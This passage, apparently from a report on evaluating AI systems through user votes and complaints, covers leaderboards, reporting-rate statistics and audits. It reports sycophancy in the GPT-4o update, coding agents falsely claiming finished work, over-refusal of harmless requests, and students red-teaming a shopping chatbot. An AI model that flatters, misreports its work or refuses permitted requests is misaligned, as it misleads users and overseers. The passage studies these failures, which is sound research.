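Prolific's leaderboard is the largest attempt to choose the voters in advance. Prolific sells access to research participants, so it has a commercial interest in showing that volunteer crowds are not good enough. Banks (2025), in *Introducing Prolific's human-centered AI model leaderboard*, criticises Arena for relying on unverified participants and invites developers to ask about having their own models evaluated. The version Banks describes was small, with about 500 people in the US using six unnamed models for six everyday tasks, such as planning a trip.

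Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), who all work at Prolific, report on a much larger version called HUMAINE in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They recruited 23,404 people in the US and the UK, paid them £9 an hour, and had them compare 28 models. They aimed to fill 22 groups, each defined by country plus age, ethnicity or political affiliation, and got between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons from each.

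Each participant chose a topic and wrote messages that went to two unnamed models at once. After at least three exchanges, the participant chose a winner or a tie on five criteria: task performance, style, smoothness of interaction, trustworthiness and safety, and overall quality. Software warned participants who put in too little effort, and the researchers removed those with three warnings, fewer than 1.6% of participants.

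To turn the choices into a ranking, Petrova and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry model that Arena uses. Each AI model gets a base score, plus adjustments for how much each age, ethnic and political group likes it. The final score weights the adjustments by the groups' shares of the population:

**population score = base score + (1/√3) × (average age adjustment + average ethnic adjustment + average political adjustment)**

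The factor 1/√3 keeps three adjustments together on roughly the same scale as one.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Rankings varied more by age than by politics or ethnicity. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Nobody can tell from Arena's votes how old its voters are, but if most are young, its ranking may place models like Magistral Medium too high.

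*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) supports the general point. It finds that different groups within Arena's own data often prefer opposite models in the same pair. It also reuses Prolific's data and shows how few votes a small group can leave for each pair of models. Among the 15 models the paper selected, one ethnic group had cast 1,392 votes, which is only about 13 for each of the 105 possible pairs.

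Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that they did not balance Prolific's sample by gender, education or income. They also did not weight by how much people use AI, which is probably the trait on which Arena's hobbyists differ most from everyone else. Because the method only adds its adjustments together, it cannot represent a model that appeals to young conservatives in particular but not to young people or conservatives in general. The weights match the general public, so they do not suit a developer who wants the opinion of chatbot users.

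The participants had also signed up with Prolific, which most people never do, so they are not a random sample either. Still, people who take part for £9 an hour are probably less motivated by a grievance than people who write in to complain. For comparing models, recruiting and paying a balanced group looks clearly better than weighting a crowd whose ages and jobs are unknown.

A balanced panel is much less useful for finding harm. On trustworthiness and safety, 65% of the comparisons ended in a tie, and Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations seldom give people a reason to judge these qualities. Panel members chatting about sport and recipes will rarely run into a dangerous answer. Evaluators still need reports from people who did run into one, and some way of estimating how many others did but never reported it.

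### Estimating the reporting rate from repeat reports

For city complaints, Liu and colleagues get such an estimate from repeat reports of the same incident. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Group the reports by incident. New York's parks department records which requests concern the same incident whenever it inspects one.
2. Start the clock at the first report. Leave that report out of the count, because without it the incident would not be in the data.
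3. Stop the clock when an inspector arrives or work begins, or after a fixed period if neither has happened.
4. Count the further reports in that time, leaving out repeat calls from the same person where possible.
5. Add up the further reports for all incidents of the same type, and divide by the total time on the clock.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one fallen branch draws two further reports in 4 days, another draws one in 6 days, and a third draws none in 10 days. That makes three further reports in a total of 20 days, or 0.15 a day. If residents report at a steady rate, a branch will lie for an average of 1/0.15 days, or just under a week, before anyone reports it. The city can work this out without knowing when any of the branches fell. The chance that a branch draws no report in ten days is e^(−0.15 × 10), or about 22%.

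Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees, using a regression to let the rate vary with the type of problem, the condition of the tree and the place. These are some of their estimates of the average time before the first report:

| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage, tree in poor condition | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
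| Roots, sewers or pavement, tree in fair condition | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

Neighbourhoods with higher incomes, more graduates and a larger share of white residents had higher reporting rates. So did densely populated ones, where more people walk past each tree. Delays by the city widened the gap. In Manhattan, the city typically resolved the most dangerous problems 2 days after they occurred, compared with 14 days in Queens.

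Liu and colleagues found the highest reporting rate of the five boroughs in Manhattan and the lowest in Brooklyn, after allowing for the type of incident, repeat callers and how long each incident had to collect reports. Simply counting repeats would have suggested that Brooklyn's residents report more than Manhattan's, since incidents drew an average of 1.67 reports each in Brooklyn and 1.12 in Manhattan. But inspectors typically took about 9 days to reach an incident in Brooklyn and about 2 in Manhattan, so Brooklyn's incidents had longer to collect reports.

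The researchers could use the storm to check the estimates, because they knew roughly when the trees had come down. The correlation between predicted and actual delays was 0.88 when they sorted incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, but only 0.20 for single incidents. The method therefore works well for comparing neighbourhoods or types of incident, but poorly for predicting when someone will report a particular tree.

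*A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2023) uses data from neighbouring areas when repeat reports are scarce. In its data on street flooding in New York, 96.5% of areas had either one report or none. Floods spread across boundaries, so an area with no reports has probably flooded if all its neighbours have reports, and has probably stayed dry if none of them do.

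Their method gives each area a hidden state, flooded or dry, and assumes that a flood in one area makes floods in neighbouring areas more likely. It also assumes that only flooded areas produce reports, with a probability that depends on who lives there. The computer then draws many thousands of combinations of hidden floods and reporting rates, favouring those that fit the actual reports. The estimated probability that an area flooded is the share of these combinations in which it is flooded.

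After Hurricane Ida in 2021, Agostini and colleagues used reports from roughly the first four hours to predict which other areas would report flooding over the following days. Given one area that later reported and one that did not, their method gave the higher probability to the area that reported 68% of the time. Using only the share of neighbouring areas that had reported was right 65% of the time. Over three storms, they estimated that the reporting rate was on average 24% higher for white residents than for Black residents. However, a version of the method that assumed the same reporting rate everywhere predicted later reports about equally well. The predictions are good evidence that many floods went unreported, but weaker evidence for the size of the gap between groups.

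### Whether the method works for AI failures

Liu and colleagues think their method could suit reports of software bugs, but they warn that it does not easily handle private incidents, such as food poisoning. Most chatbot failures are also private. People who report a fallen tree are clearly describing the same tree because it has a location, whereas two people who received bad medical advice from a chatbot asked different questions and got different answers.

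An analyst could still treat similar failures as one incident, but the result would then depend on that decision. For example, if 100 reports of wrong doses from an AI scribe all count as one fault, there are 99 further reports, and the reporting rate looks very high. If each counts as a separate fault, there are no further reports, and the estimated rate is zero. The hospital's largest group of comments mixed misspelt drug names, wrong doses and invented details, and nobody can tell from the comments whether these have one cause or several.

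The method also assumes that people report independently. In the GPT-4o case, users read each other's posts and added their own. Some people repeated a report only because they had seen earlier ones, so the calculation would overestimate how readily people report and underestimate how many failures went unreported.

Even when reports are independent, the result is the rate per incident, not the share of noticed failures that people report. A fault in a chatbot with a hundred million users will be reported repeatedly within minutes, even if hardly anyone who encounters it reports it. To convert one rate into the other, the analyst must know how many people encountered and noticed the fault.

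Using neighbours is no easier, because someone would have to decide which uses of a chatbot count as neighbours, perhaps by topic or language. Floods can be expected in adjacent streets because water spreads, but an AI scribe that garbles notes about sleep medicine may be fine at cardiology. Agostini and colleagues also assume that no reports are false, which is reasonable for flooded streets but not for chatbots, whose users sometimes complain about correct answers.

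The method looks most promising for a narrow class of clearly defined faults that affect many people separately. For example, clinicians complained that the scribe left out telephone numbers they had dictated. Any clinician who dictates a number can notice this fault without hearing about it from a colleague. The hospital could log each complaint as a repeat, stop measuring time when the supplier fixes the fault, and count the appointments in which someone dictated a number. There is no similarly easy way to track harmful advice in private conversations.

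### Inviting a random sample to report

A developer or a hospital could settle much of this dispute by running both methods at once. It would leave its ordinary reporting system open to volunteers. In the same month, it would ask a random sample of, say, 2,000 people from its full list of users to fill in the same form about the same product. It would pay the people in this sample whether or not they had anything to report, and remind those who did not answer.

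The analyst would then weight the volunteers by age, country and whatever else the company knows about them, and compare them with the random sample. If the two agreed on how common each type of failure was, this kind of correction would have passed a fair test. If they still differed, the difference would show how much the urge to complain had distorted the reports. In the invented example of harmful medical advice, the random sample would give 6.6%, with a margin of error of about 1.1 points if everyone replied, against 17% from the weighted volunteers. The company could use that ratio to correct later reports if it stayed stable, and could check whether it did by repeating the comparison before and after a burst of publicity.

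If only a third of the 2,000 replied, selection bias would return. To check for it, the company could offer a larger payment to half of the 2,000, chosen at random, and see whether the extra people who replied gave different answers. A sample of 2,000 is also too small to reveal a failure that affects one user in 10,000. The company would still have to rely on volunteers to report rare failures, and could use the random sample only to judge how far to trust volunteers' reports of common ones.

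The hospital system with the AI scribes came fairly close to this design. Besides collecting comments, it sent a survey to every physician who used a scribe, and 279 replied. They described invented diagnoses and wrong immunisation records but also praised the scribe for preventing typing mistakes, so the survey was more balanced than the comments. However, answering was voluntary, and only 50 of the 279 used the product that the comments were about. The 415 physicians who never commented would be the best to ask next. A random hundred of them could go back over their last ten notes and say whether they had also found wrong doses but corrected them without commenting.

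## Whether users recognise good and bad answers

Choosing the right people to ask does not help if they cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. A voter may prefer the better answer, or just the longer, more confident or more flattering one. A user who reports problems may miss the worst failures and complain about answers that were fine.

Approving a bad answer and objecting to a good one are different errors, but a count of complaints does not separate them. In an invented example, a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 100 of which contain a mistake, and every user who thinks they see a mistake objects.

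| | Bad answers | Good answers |
|---|---|---|
| User objects | 40 | 45 |
| User does not object | 60 | 855 |

Users object to 40% of the bad answers and 5% of the good ones. Of their 85 objections, 45 are about answers with nothing wrong in them. A developer who knew that there were about 100 mistakes and saw 85 objections might think that users had caught nearly all of them, when they had missed 60.

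### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of users approving bad answers is the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* came out within days and described the model as "overly flattering or agreeable". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, added that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

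Users' ratings probably helped cause this sycophancy. OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, the company scores them using several signals, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not say how much of the effect came from these ratings alone.

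Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company looks at their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how they use the product. These users seemed to like the update. The only warning came from some of the in-house experts who had chatted with the model. They said it "felt" slightly off, but none of them named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI chose to trust the users over the experts and released the update.

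The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Dai and colleagues found users complaining that the model had become worse at quantitative tasks, and sharing conversations in which it endorsed the belief that the Earth is flat. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user objected that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

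This episode supports both sides of the dispute. Users' ratings helped to create the fault and then failed to reveal it, but users' complaints exposed it within days. Both can happen because an average rating depends on what most users think, while a few users who notice a fault can raise the alarm. If 90% of users enjoyed the flattery and 10% saw it as a fault, the average rating would go up and the update would pass its A/B test. But OpenAI put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week, so 10% would be 50 million people. If one in 10,000 of those complained in public, there would be 5,000 complaints. The complaints prove that some users recognised the problem, but they are very weak evidence of what share did.

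Users' opinions of an answer may also change over time. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change. Someone might enjoy being called brilliant at first and find it creepy a few days later, but their thumbs-up would already be in the data. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good, which in effect means relying less on ratings and more on the experts' unease.

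### What wins votes

The GPT-4o case does not show how many users were fooled, because nobody knows how many of the answers they rated were bad. Researchers can avoid this problem by using answers whose flaws they know. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Anyone can see that an answer is short, but finding a false statement requires knowing the subject or looking it up.

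Arena's users had suspected something similar in the summer of 2024, when GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked near the top. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined its contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that GPT-4o-mini used many lists and line breaks, while Claude refused "a tad too many requests". Voters seem most likely to object to a good answer when it is a refusal. Someone who asks for help with something dangerous will probably vote for whichever model helps, even if the other was right to refuse. But if Claude was refusing harmless requests too, some of the votes against it were fair, and the votes alone do not show which.

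Arena's style control dates from August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group behind Arena, explains how it adds style to the ranking formula:

**probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B + style effect))**

The style effect adds together four differences between the answers: their length and their numbers of headings, lists and passages in bold. Each difference is relative to the total for both answers:

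**relative difference = (amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)**

An answer of 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) is only slightly longer than one of 500, and the relative difference is 0.02. An answer of 40 tokens is also 20 tokens longer than one of 20, but that makes it twice as long, and the relative difference is 0.33. The calculation rescales these differences, multiplies each by a coefficient, and fits the coefficients and the models' scores to the votes together.

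Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, while the other three were between 0.019 and 0.031. If two models have equal scores, an advantage of one unit on the rescaled measure of length raises a model's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists tend to be longer.

The adjustment moved some models a long way:

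| Model | Overall rank before | Overall rank after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |

In 2025 Arena extended the method to emojis and tone, using a language model to classify each chatbot's tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some people ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 fell in the rankings, while the drier Claude 3.7 rose. A developer who trained a model to win these votes would push it in the direction GPT-4o went, although people who like enthusiasm don't necessarily like flattery.

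### Why the adjustment cannot reach correctness

Some influences on votes are easy to remove. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes an experiment that began in March 2026. The site turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into contests between two models, and voters favoured the answer on the left. Arena added a term to its formula to correct for this. The correction is safe because an answer's position on the screen doesn't affect its quality.

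Length is harder to adjust for, because an answer that works through a problem step by step is longer and may also be more likely to be correct. Adjusting for length would then also remove some of the effect of quality. LMSYS acknowledged this and said that it hoped to run randomised trials. The effect of style also varies with the task. In August 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported that style affected votes on search models differently, so the site went back to showing unadjusted scores for search by default.

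No adjustment can recover what voters failed to see. Suppose Model A gives a correct answer and Model B gives a longer one containing an error. Voters who notice the error choose A. The others judge by appearance, and 60% of them choose B. A perfect adjustment for length would only make this second group split evenly.

| Share of voters who notice the error | Votes for A | Votes for A after adjustment |
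|---|---|---|
| 30% | 58% | 65% |
| 10% | 46% | 55% |
| None | 40% | 50% |

The middle row is the best argument for public voting. Nine in ten voters don't know which answer is right, but once the effect of length is removed, the votes of those who do know are enough to put A ahead. A site with millions of votes can easily detect a lead of that size. In the bottom row, the adjustment removes B's unfair lead but leaves the right answer tied with the wrong one. To do better, the formula would need a term for whether each answer is correct, which someone would have to supply by checking the answers.

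Arena has tried to get more informed votes by selecting prompts. Since November 2025, its Expert leaderboard has used only the 5.5% of prompts that show the most specific and demanding reasoning. People who can write such prompts may be better at judging the answers, but Arena does not test the voters. Its ranking of AI agents already uses the computer's records, and in October 2026 it introduced an Alignment Index that ranks agents on failures such as bluffing about unfinished work and taking unauthorised actions.

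### People who look for harm

Unlike Arena's voters, who are not looking for anything in particular, the 45 university students in *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) were asked to search for harmful biases in Stable Diffusion, which makes images from written descriptions. The students saw examples of biases that experts had already found, then spent 40 minutes trying prompts of their own. They submitted 164 reports.

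Comparing images helped the students notice problems. One student thought the images for "Pakistani people" looked fine until they saw the images for "Indian people", which were of much higher quality. In about three-quarters of the reports, students compared the results of different prompts. Other students found harms only when they looked back through their earlier images. Someone using an image generator for a school project would see one set of pictures and move on, so ordinary users probably notice a smaller share of harms than these students did.

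The expert examples that students had seen also affected what they noticed. Students who viewed more of them submitted more reports per prompt they tried, but these reports were often close variations on the examples. Race and gender made up 69% of the tags students used to identify who was affected. A system that teaches people what to report will get more reports of those things, which helps find harms but makes it hard to learn which harms are most common.

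Deng and colleagues then recruited 84 other people online to read the reports and say whether they understood why the student had found the images harmful. On average, about 80% said they did. Understanding is weaker support for a report than agreement, because a reader can understand a complaint and still think the images are harmless. When few readers understood a report, it was usually because the report was unclear.

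In a few cases, everyone on the research team understood the harm but most of the readers did not. Deng and colleagues suspect that the students who reported these harms belonged to marginalised groups with few members among the readers. If so, a developer who kept only the reports that most readers understood would lose some findings that only those students could have made. The researchers may also have read too much into the images, and the study had no independent standard to rule this out.

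Several AI developers who looked at the results thought the disagreements in the students' written discussions could complement the majority votes their teams already used. One of them preferred discussion to the readers' verdicts, especially for disputed reports. In one discussion, a student disputed a report about images of an "angry person" and "angry women", pointing out that the men and women had very similar expressions. Unlike a vote of 60 to 40, an argument like that gives a developer a specific claim to check against the images.

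### AI help for people testing AI

Software could point out failures that people overlook. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, tested this with 71 students, most of whom had never tried to break an AI system. Each student tried to make a shopping chatbot fail, for 12 minutes without help and 12 minutes with AI assistance. About half had the assistance first.

The assistance came from three AI tools. One suggested prompts, such as a question about which supplements could replace a diabetes medicine that the shopper's mother could not afford. When the student ended a conversation, another tool flagged possible failures in it, and the third drafted a report. The student could ignore or change anything the tools produced.

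| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | 248 | 310 |
| Prompts that the student judged successful | 11 (4.4%) | 51 (16.5%) |
| Median length of report | 16 words | 52 words |

The average success rate per student rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. Thirty students did better with the AI and six did worse. The other 35 found no failures with or without it.

A prompt counted as a success if the student decided that the chatbot had failed. The AI may have helped students to cause more failures or to notice more of them, or it may have persuaded them that good answers were bad. When students had the AI but wrote their own prompts, 12.9% of those prompts succeeded, compared with 4.4% when they had no AI. Park and colleagues suggest that the students picked up ideas from the suggested prompts. But the tool that flags failures was also checking the responses to the students' own prompts, so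 it could account for some of the difference.

That tool flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 responses, or 89%. In 264 of those cases, the student recorded the same type of failure as the tool. Students submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged, and one said that with the AI they "didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

The totals indicate that the students did not simply accept whatever the AI told them. They judged only 51 prompts successful, so at least 224 of the responses that the tool flagged did not count as failures in their final verdict. Either the tool flagged many good answers or the students let many bad ones pass. One student said that the tool had caught several safety failures they would have missed, and another said that it flagged safe conversations for trivial reasons.

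Park and colleagues recommend that experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved AI help, which would show how much of the increase was real. The four industry specialists they interviewed also wanted to evaluate the AI tools, and one worried that AI-written prompts drift towards the average and explore too little. In this study the tools and the shopping chatbot were all versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, so they may well have shared blind spots.

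### Planting known mistakes

None of these studies measures how often people notice failures in ordinary use. The students knew that they were looking for faults, and Wu and Aji's judges knew that they were there to judge. A direct test would plant mistakes in the answers that people receive while they are using a chatbot for their own purposes:

1. Ask a random sample of users to agree that, over the next six months, a few of their answers will contain a deliberate mistake.
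2. Have experts prepare correct answers to common questions, and a second version of each with one flaw, such as a wrong date, an invented source or undeserved praise. Keep the length and layout the same.
3. When a participant asks one of these questions, choose at random which version to show.
4. Record whether the participant objects. Soon afterwards, ask whether anything in the answer seemed wrong, and then reveal the mistake.

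The question in the last step separates people who noticed nothing from people who noticed but kept quiet. The correct versions matter as much as the flawed ones because they show how often people object to good answers. If 400 participants each saw one invented source and 30% noticed, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points either way.

With both rates, an analyst could work back from ordinary objections to the share of answers that are bad:

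**share of bad answers = (share of answers objected to − objection rate for good answers) / (objection rate for bad answers − objection rate for good answers)**

In the example of the 1,000 answers, this gives (8.5% − 5%) / (40% − 5%) = 10%, which is correct. Evaluators would have to do this calculation separately for each type of failure, since people who spot wrong dates may not recognise flattery.

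The test would probably overestimate how often users recognise mistakes, because people who know that mistakes are coming are likely to read more carefully. Spreading a few mistakes over six months would reduce this effect, and a fall in the recognition rate over that time would suggest that people had been more careful at first. Planting a wrong dose of medicine would be unethical, so the recognition rate for the most dangerous failures would remain a guess.

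Arena could run a simpler version almost immediately, with its visitors' consent. It would show the same answer twice, once with a planted error, and count the votes for the correct version. If voters who notice the error choose the correct version and the others split evenly, the share who noticed is twice the correct version's share of the votes, minus one. For example, if the correct version won 65% of the votes, 30% of voters would have noticed the error.

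## Baselines: turning reports into rates

A company can plant mistakes in its own product to learn how many failures its users miss, but an outsider working from complaints cannot, and usually does not know how many people used the product either. Some researchers think outsiders can still learn about rates by comparing reports with one another, or with public data on who uses the product. Others would score a sample of ordinary conversations instead.

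### What would have happened anyway

Vaccine safety monitoring has faced this problem for decades. Some vaccinated people fall ill by coincidence, so analysts first estimate how many would have done so without the vaccine:

**expected cases = number of doses × cases per dose that would occur anyway**

Analysts then compare the number of reported cases with this baseline. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai and colleagues mention a baseline of at most 2 cases per million doses for myocarditis, the heart inflammation linked to Covid-19 vaccines. Suppose young men received 5 million doses and 60 cases were reported (both numbers are invented). Analysts would expect at most 10 cases, so the reports are at least six times the baseline.

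Under-reporting cannot explain an excess like this. If doctors and patients reported only half the cases, the true number would be 120 and the excess would be even larger. But under-reporting can hide an excess. Eight reports against an expected ten would not rule one out, because the true number might be 16 or 80. Duplicates and wrong diagnoses inflate the count, so somebody has to check the reports before trusting a small excess.

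For chatbots, the right baseline depends on the harm. A chatbot's false claim that it has finished a task could not occur without the chatbot, so the useful comparison is with other models or earlier versions. Delusions, however, also occur without chatbots. If one adult in 5,000 has a first psychotic episode each year, then about 100,000 of the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week in spring 2025 would have one within a year even if the chatbot had no effect.

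The number of accounts in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, 185, cannot establish whether chatbots cause delusions. To learn anything from that number, an analyst would need to know how many people used chatbots heavily and how many of them fell ill. The chatbot's messages in each case are better evidence than the count.

### Comparing reports with other reports

Drug-safety analysts often don't know how many people took a drug. One of their standard tools, the reporting odds ratio, needs only the reports. It measures whether one kind of complaint makes up an unusually large share of the complaints about one product.

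Suppose a public database holds 1,000 reports about coding agents, 200 of them about Model A. In some of the reports, users complain that the agent falsely claimed to have finished its work.

| | False claims of completion | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Other models | 60 | 740 | 800 |

For Model A, the odds that a report concerns a false claim are 40 to 160, or 0.25. For the other models they are 60 to 740, or about 0.08. The reporting odds ratio is

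(40 / 160) / (60 / 740) ≈ 3.1

With counts this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.0 to 4.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The calculation needs no denominator because the number of uses affects both counts in a table row equally. If ten times as many people used Model A, the database would hold about 400 reports of false claims and 1,600 others, and the odds would still be 0.25. A prominent report button wouldn't change the odds either, as long as it increased reports of every kind of failure by the same factor.

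However, the overall failure rate cancels out along with the number of uses. A model that failed ten times as often in every way would have the same odds ratio. The ratio can also rise because a model improves. If Model A's developer halved its other faults, the 160 would fall to 80 and the ratio would double to 6.2, even though Model A made as many false claims as before. Publicity about those false claims could also raise the ratio by prompting more people to report them.

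The choice of comparison also matters. If the "other models" were mostly chatbots that answer questions and never carry out tasks, they would have few chances to report unfinished work as done, and almost any coding agent would look bad beside them.

Coding agents provide a real example of a share and a rate moving in opposite directions. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 sessions for failures that the developer objected to. Between February 2025 and April 2026, there were fewer of these failures per user message, but the share of them in which the agent had misreported its own work rose. Tang and colleagues could see both trends because they had the sessions. Someone with only the complaints would have seen only the rising share and might have concluded that agents were becoming less honest.

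Even the rising share has more than one explanation. Developers complained about misreporting in 27% of failures when they used agents from the command line and 20% when they used them inside a code editor, and command-line sessions became more common in the later months. Within each type of session, the rise was not statistically significant.

A high odds ratio is therefore a good reason to investigate Model A's claims of completion, but not to tell the public that Model A makes three times as many false claims.

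### A limit on how much groups over-report

Dai and colleagues get further by comparing groups of people who use the same system. They ask whether some group, such as young men or Black applicants, suffers more harm than average. Their method requires knowing each group's share of the reference population, meaning everyone who could have reported. It also requires an assumption about how much reporting differs between groups.

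They summarise reporting in a single number:

**report-to-incidence ratio = share of people who report / share of people who suffer the harm**

If 2% of users suffer a harm and 0.1% of users report it, the ratio of reports to harm is 0.05. Some reports are mistaken, so a group can have a high ratio either because its members report more of the harm they suffer or because they complain more when nothing went wrong.

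A group's over-representation is its share of the reports divided by its share of the population. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, 200,000 of them under 25, and receives 1,000 reports, 350 of them from people under 25. This group makes up 20% of the users and 35% of the reports, so its over-representation is 35/20, or 1.75.

Comparing how often people report gives the same figure. In the group, 350 of 200,000 people reported, or 0.175%. Among all users, 1,000 in a million did, or 0.1%. The first rate is 1.75 times the second. By Bayes' rule, the two calculations agree for any numbers.

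By definition, the share of people who report equals the share who suffer the harm multiplied by the report-to-incidence ratio. That is true for the group and for the whole population. Dividing one by the other gives

**over-representation = relative risk × (group's report-to-incidence ratio / overall report-to-incidence ratio)**

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the rate for everyone. Nobody can observe the term in brackets from reports alone, but an analyst may be willing to assume that it is no larger than some limit *b*. In that case

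**relative risk ≥ over-representation / b**

which completes the proof. In the example that Dai and colleagues give, no group's report-to-incidence ratio is more than 25% above the average, so *b* is 1.25. A group with an over-representation of at least 1.75 then has a relative risk of at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4. Its members suffer the harm at least 40% more often than average.

The result is attractive because the analyst need not know whether users report one failure in ten or one in ten thousand. But it depends on the value of *b*. With a limit of 2 instead of 1.25, the same reports would show only that the relative risk is at least 0.875, which is compatible with the group being slightly safer than average. Reporting can easily vary that much. Liu and colleagues found a threefold difference in reporting about street trees between two parts of one city.

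Dai and colleagues also derive a formula for the group's actual rate of harm:

**group's rate of harm = (over-representation − rate of false reports) / (rate of true reports − rate of false reports)**

The rate of true reports is how often harmed members of the group report, and the rate of false reports is how often unharmed members do. Both are multiples of the population's average reporting rate. In their example, the over-representation is 1.5, unharmed members report as often as the average person, and harmed members report twice as often. This gives (1.5 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 0.5, so half the group has suffered the harm.

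That answer depends far more on assumptions about reporting than the relative risk does. Suppose instead that only harmed people report, and that one person in 1,000 in the whole population is harmed. Harmed people then report at 1,000 times the average rate, and the formula gives 1.5/1,000, or 0.15%. An over-representation of 1.5 is thus compatible with harm to half the group or to about one member in 700. An outsider who knows little about reporting should use the relative risk instead.

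### Checking after every report

Reports arrive one at a time, and an administrator will want to know about a problem as soon as possible. But an ordinary statistical test repeated every morning will eventually give a false alarm by chance. Dai and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, which remain valid however often the analyst checks the data.

The version that worked best in their experiments resembles a gambler who bets on where the next report will come from. Take the group that makes up 20% of users, and suppose the analyst wants to know whether it sends more than 1.25 times its share of reports, or 25%. The gambler starts with £1. With moderate stakes, each report from the group multiplies the money by 1.375, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.875. If the group sends exactly 25% of reports, the bet is fair, because

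0.25 × 1.375 + 0.75 × 0.875 = 1

If the group sends less than that, the gambler loses on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then guarantees that the money has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching £10. So if it does reach £10, the analyst raises an alarm, accepting a 10% risk of being wrong. If the group really sends 35% of the reports, this typically takes about 93 reports. (The actual test adjusts the stakes as reports come in.)

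Watching many groups at once creates more chances for a false alarm, so the threshold has to rise in proportion to the number of groups. For 29 groups the threshold is £290, and the alarm goes off after about 230 reports. Because winnings multiply, watching 58 groups would add only about 28 reports.

Dai and colleagues tried the tests on reports of myocarditis from the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which takes voluntary reports from patients and compulsory ones from health workers and manufacturers. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, and used government figures on who had been vaccinated for the reference population. These figures gave age and sex separately, so the researchers estimated the share of males aged 12 to 17, for example, by multiplying the share who were male by the share aged 12 to 17.

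They assumed that no group sends mistaken reports at more than twice the average reporting rate. On that assumption, any group with an over-representation above 2 must include some people who really were harmed. Here is when the betting test would have raised the alarm in 2021, for that limit and two stricter ones:

| Over-representation above | Males aged 18–29 | Males aged 12–17 |
|---|---|---|
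| 2 | 61 reports, 23 March | 241 reports, 8 May |
| 2.5 | 69 reports, 28 March | 259 reports, 11 May |
| 3 | 80 reports, 5 April | 302 reports, 15 May |

The younger group came later partly because regulators did not authorise a vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until May. The studies that identified young men as the worst-affected group appeared months after these dates, so the test might have saved time.

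Dai and colleagues knew which illness to look for, although they point out that an administrator could have learned this from doctors' case studies in early 2021. More seriously, young men get myocarditis more often than other people even without a vaccine, so a test that compares the reports only with the mix of vaccinated people could flag young men for that reason alone. Showing that the vaccine raised their risk still requires comparing observed with expected cases. Dai and colleagues did not use the expected rate in their test, partly because such figures depend on an unknown reporting rate.

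Mortgages allowed a stricter check because US lenders must disclose their decisions, so the researchers could calculate the true rates of harm. They counted applicants as harmed if a lender refused them a loan despite their low debts relative to income. They took about 183,000 refused applications to three large lenders in 2019, sorted applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age, and simulated who would file a report. In the most favourable simulation, refused applicants with healthy finances were most likely to report. In another, everyone who was refused reported. In the least favourable, applicants with the weakest finances were most likely to report.

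The table gives the average number of reports before the betting test's first alarm, with the true relative risk of the group it flagged:

| Who complains | Over-representation above 1.2 | Over-representation above 1.8 |
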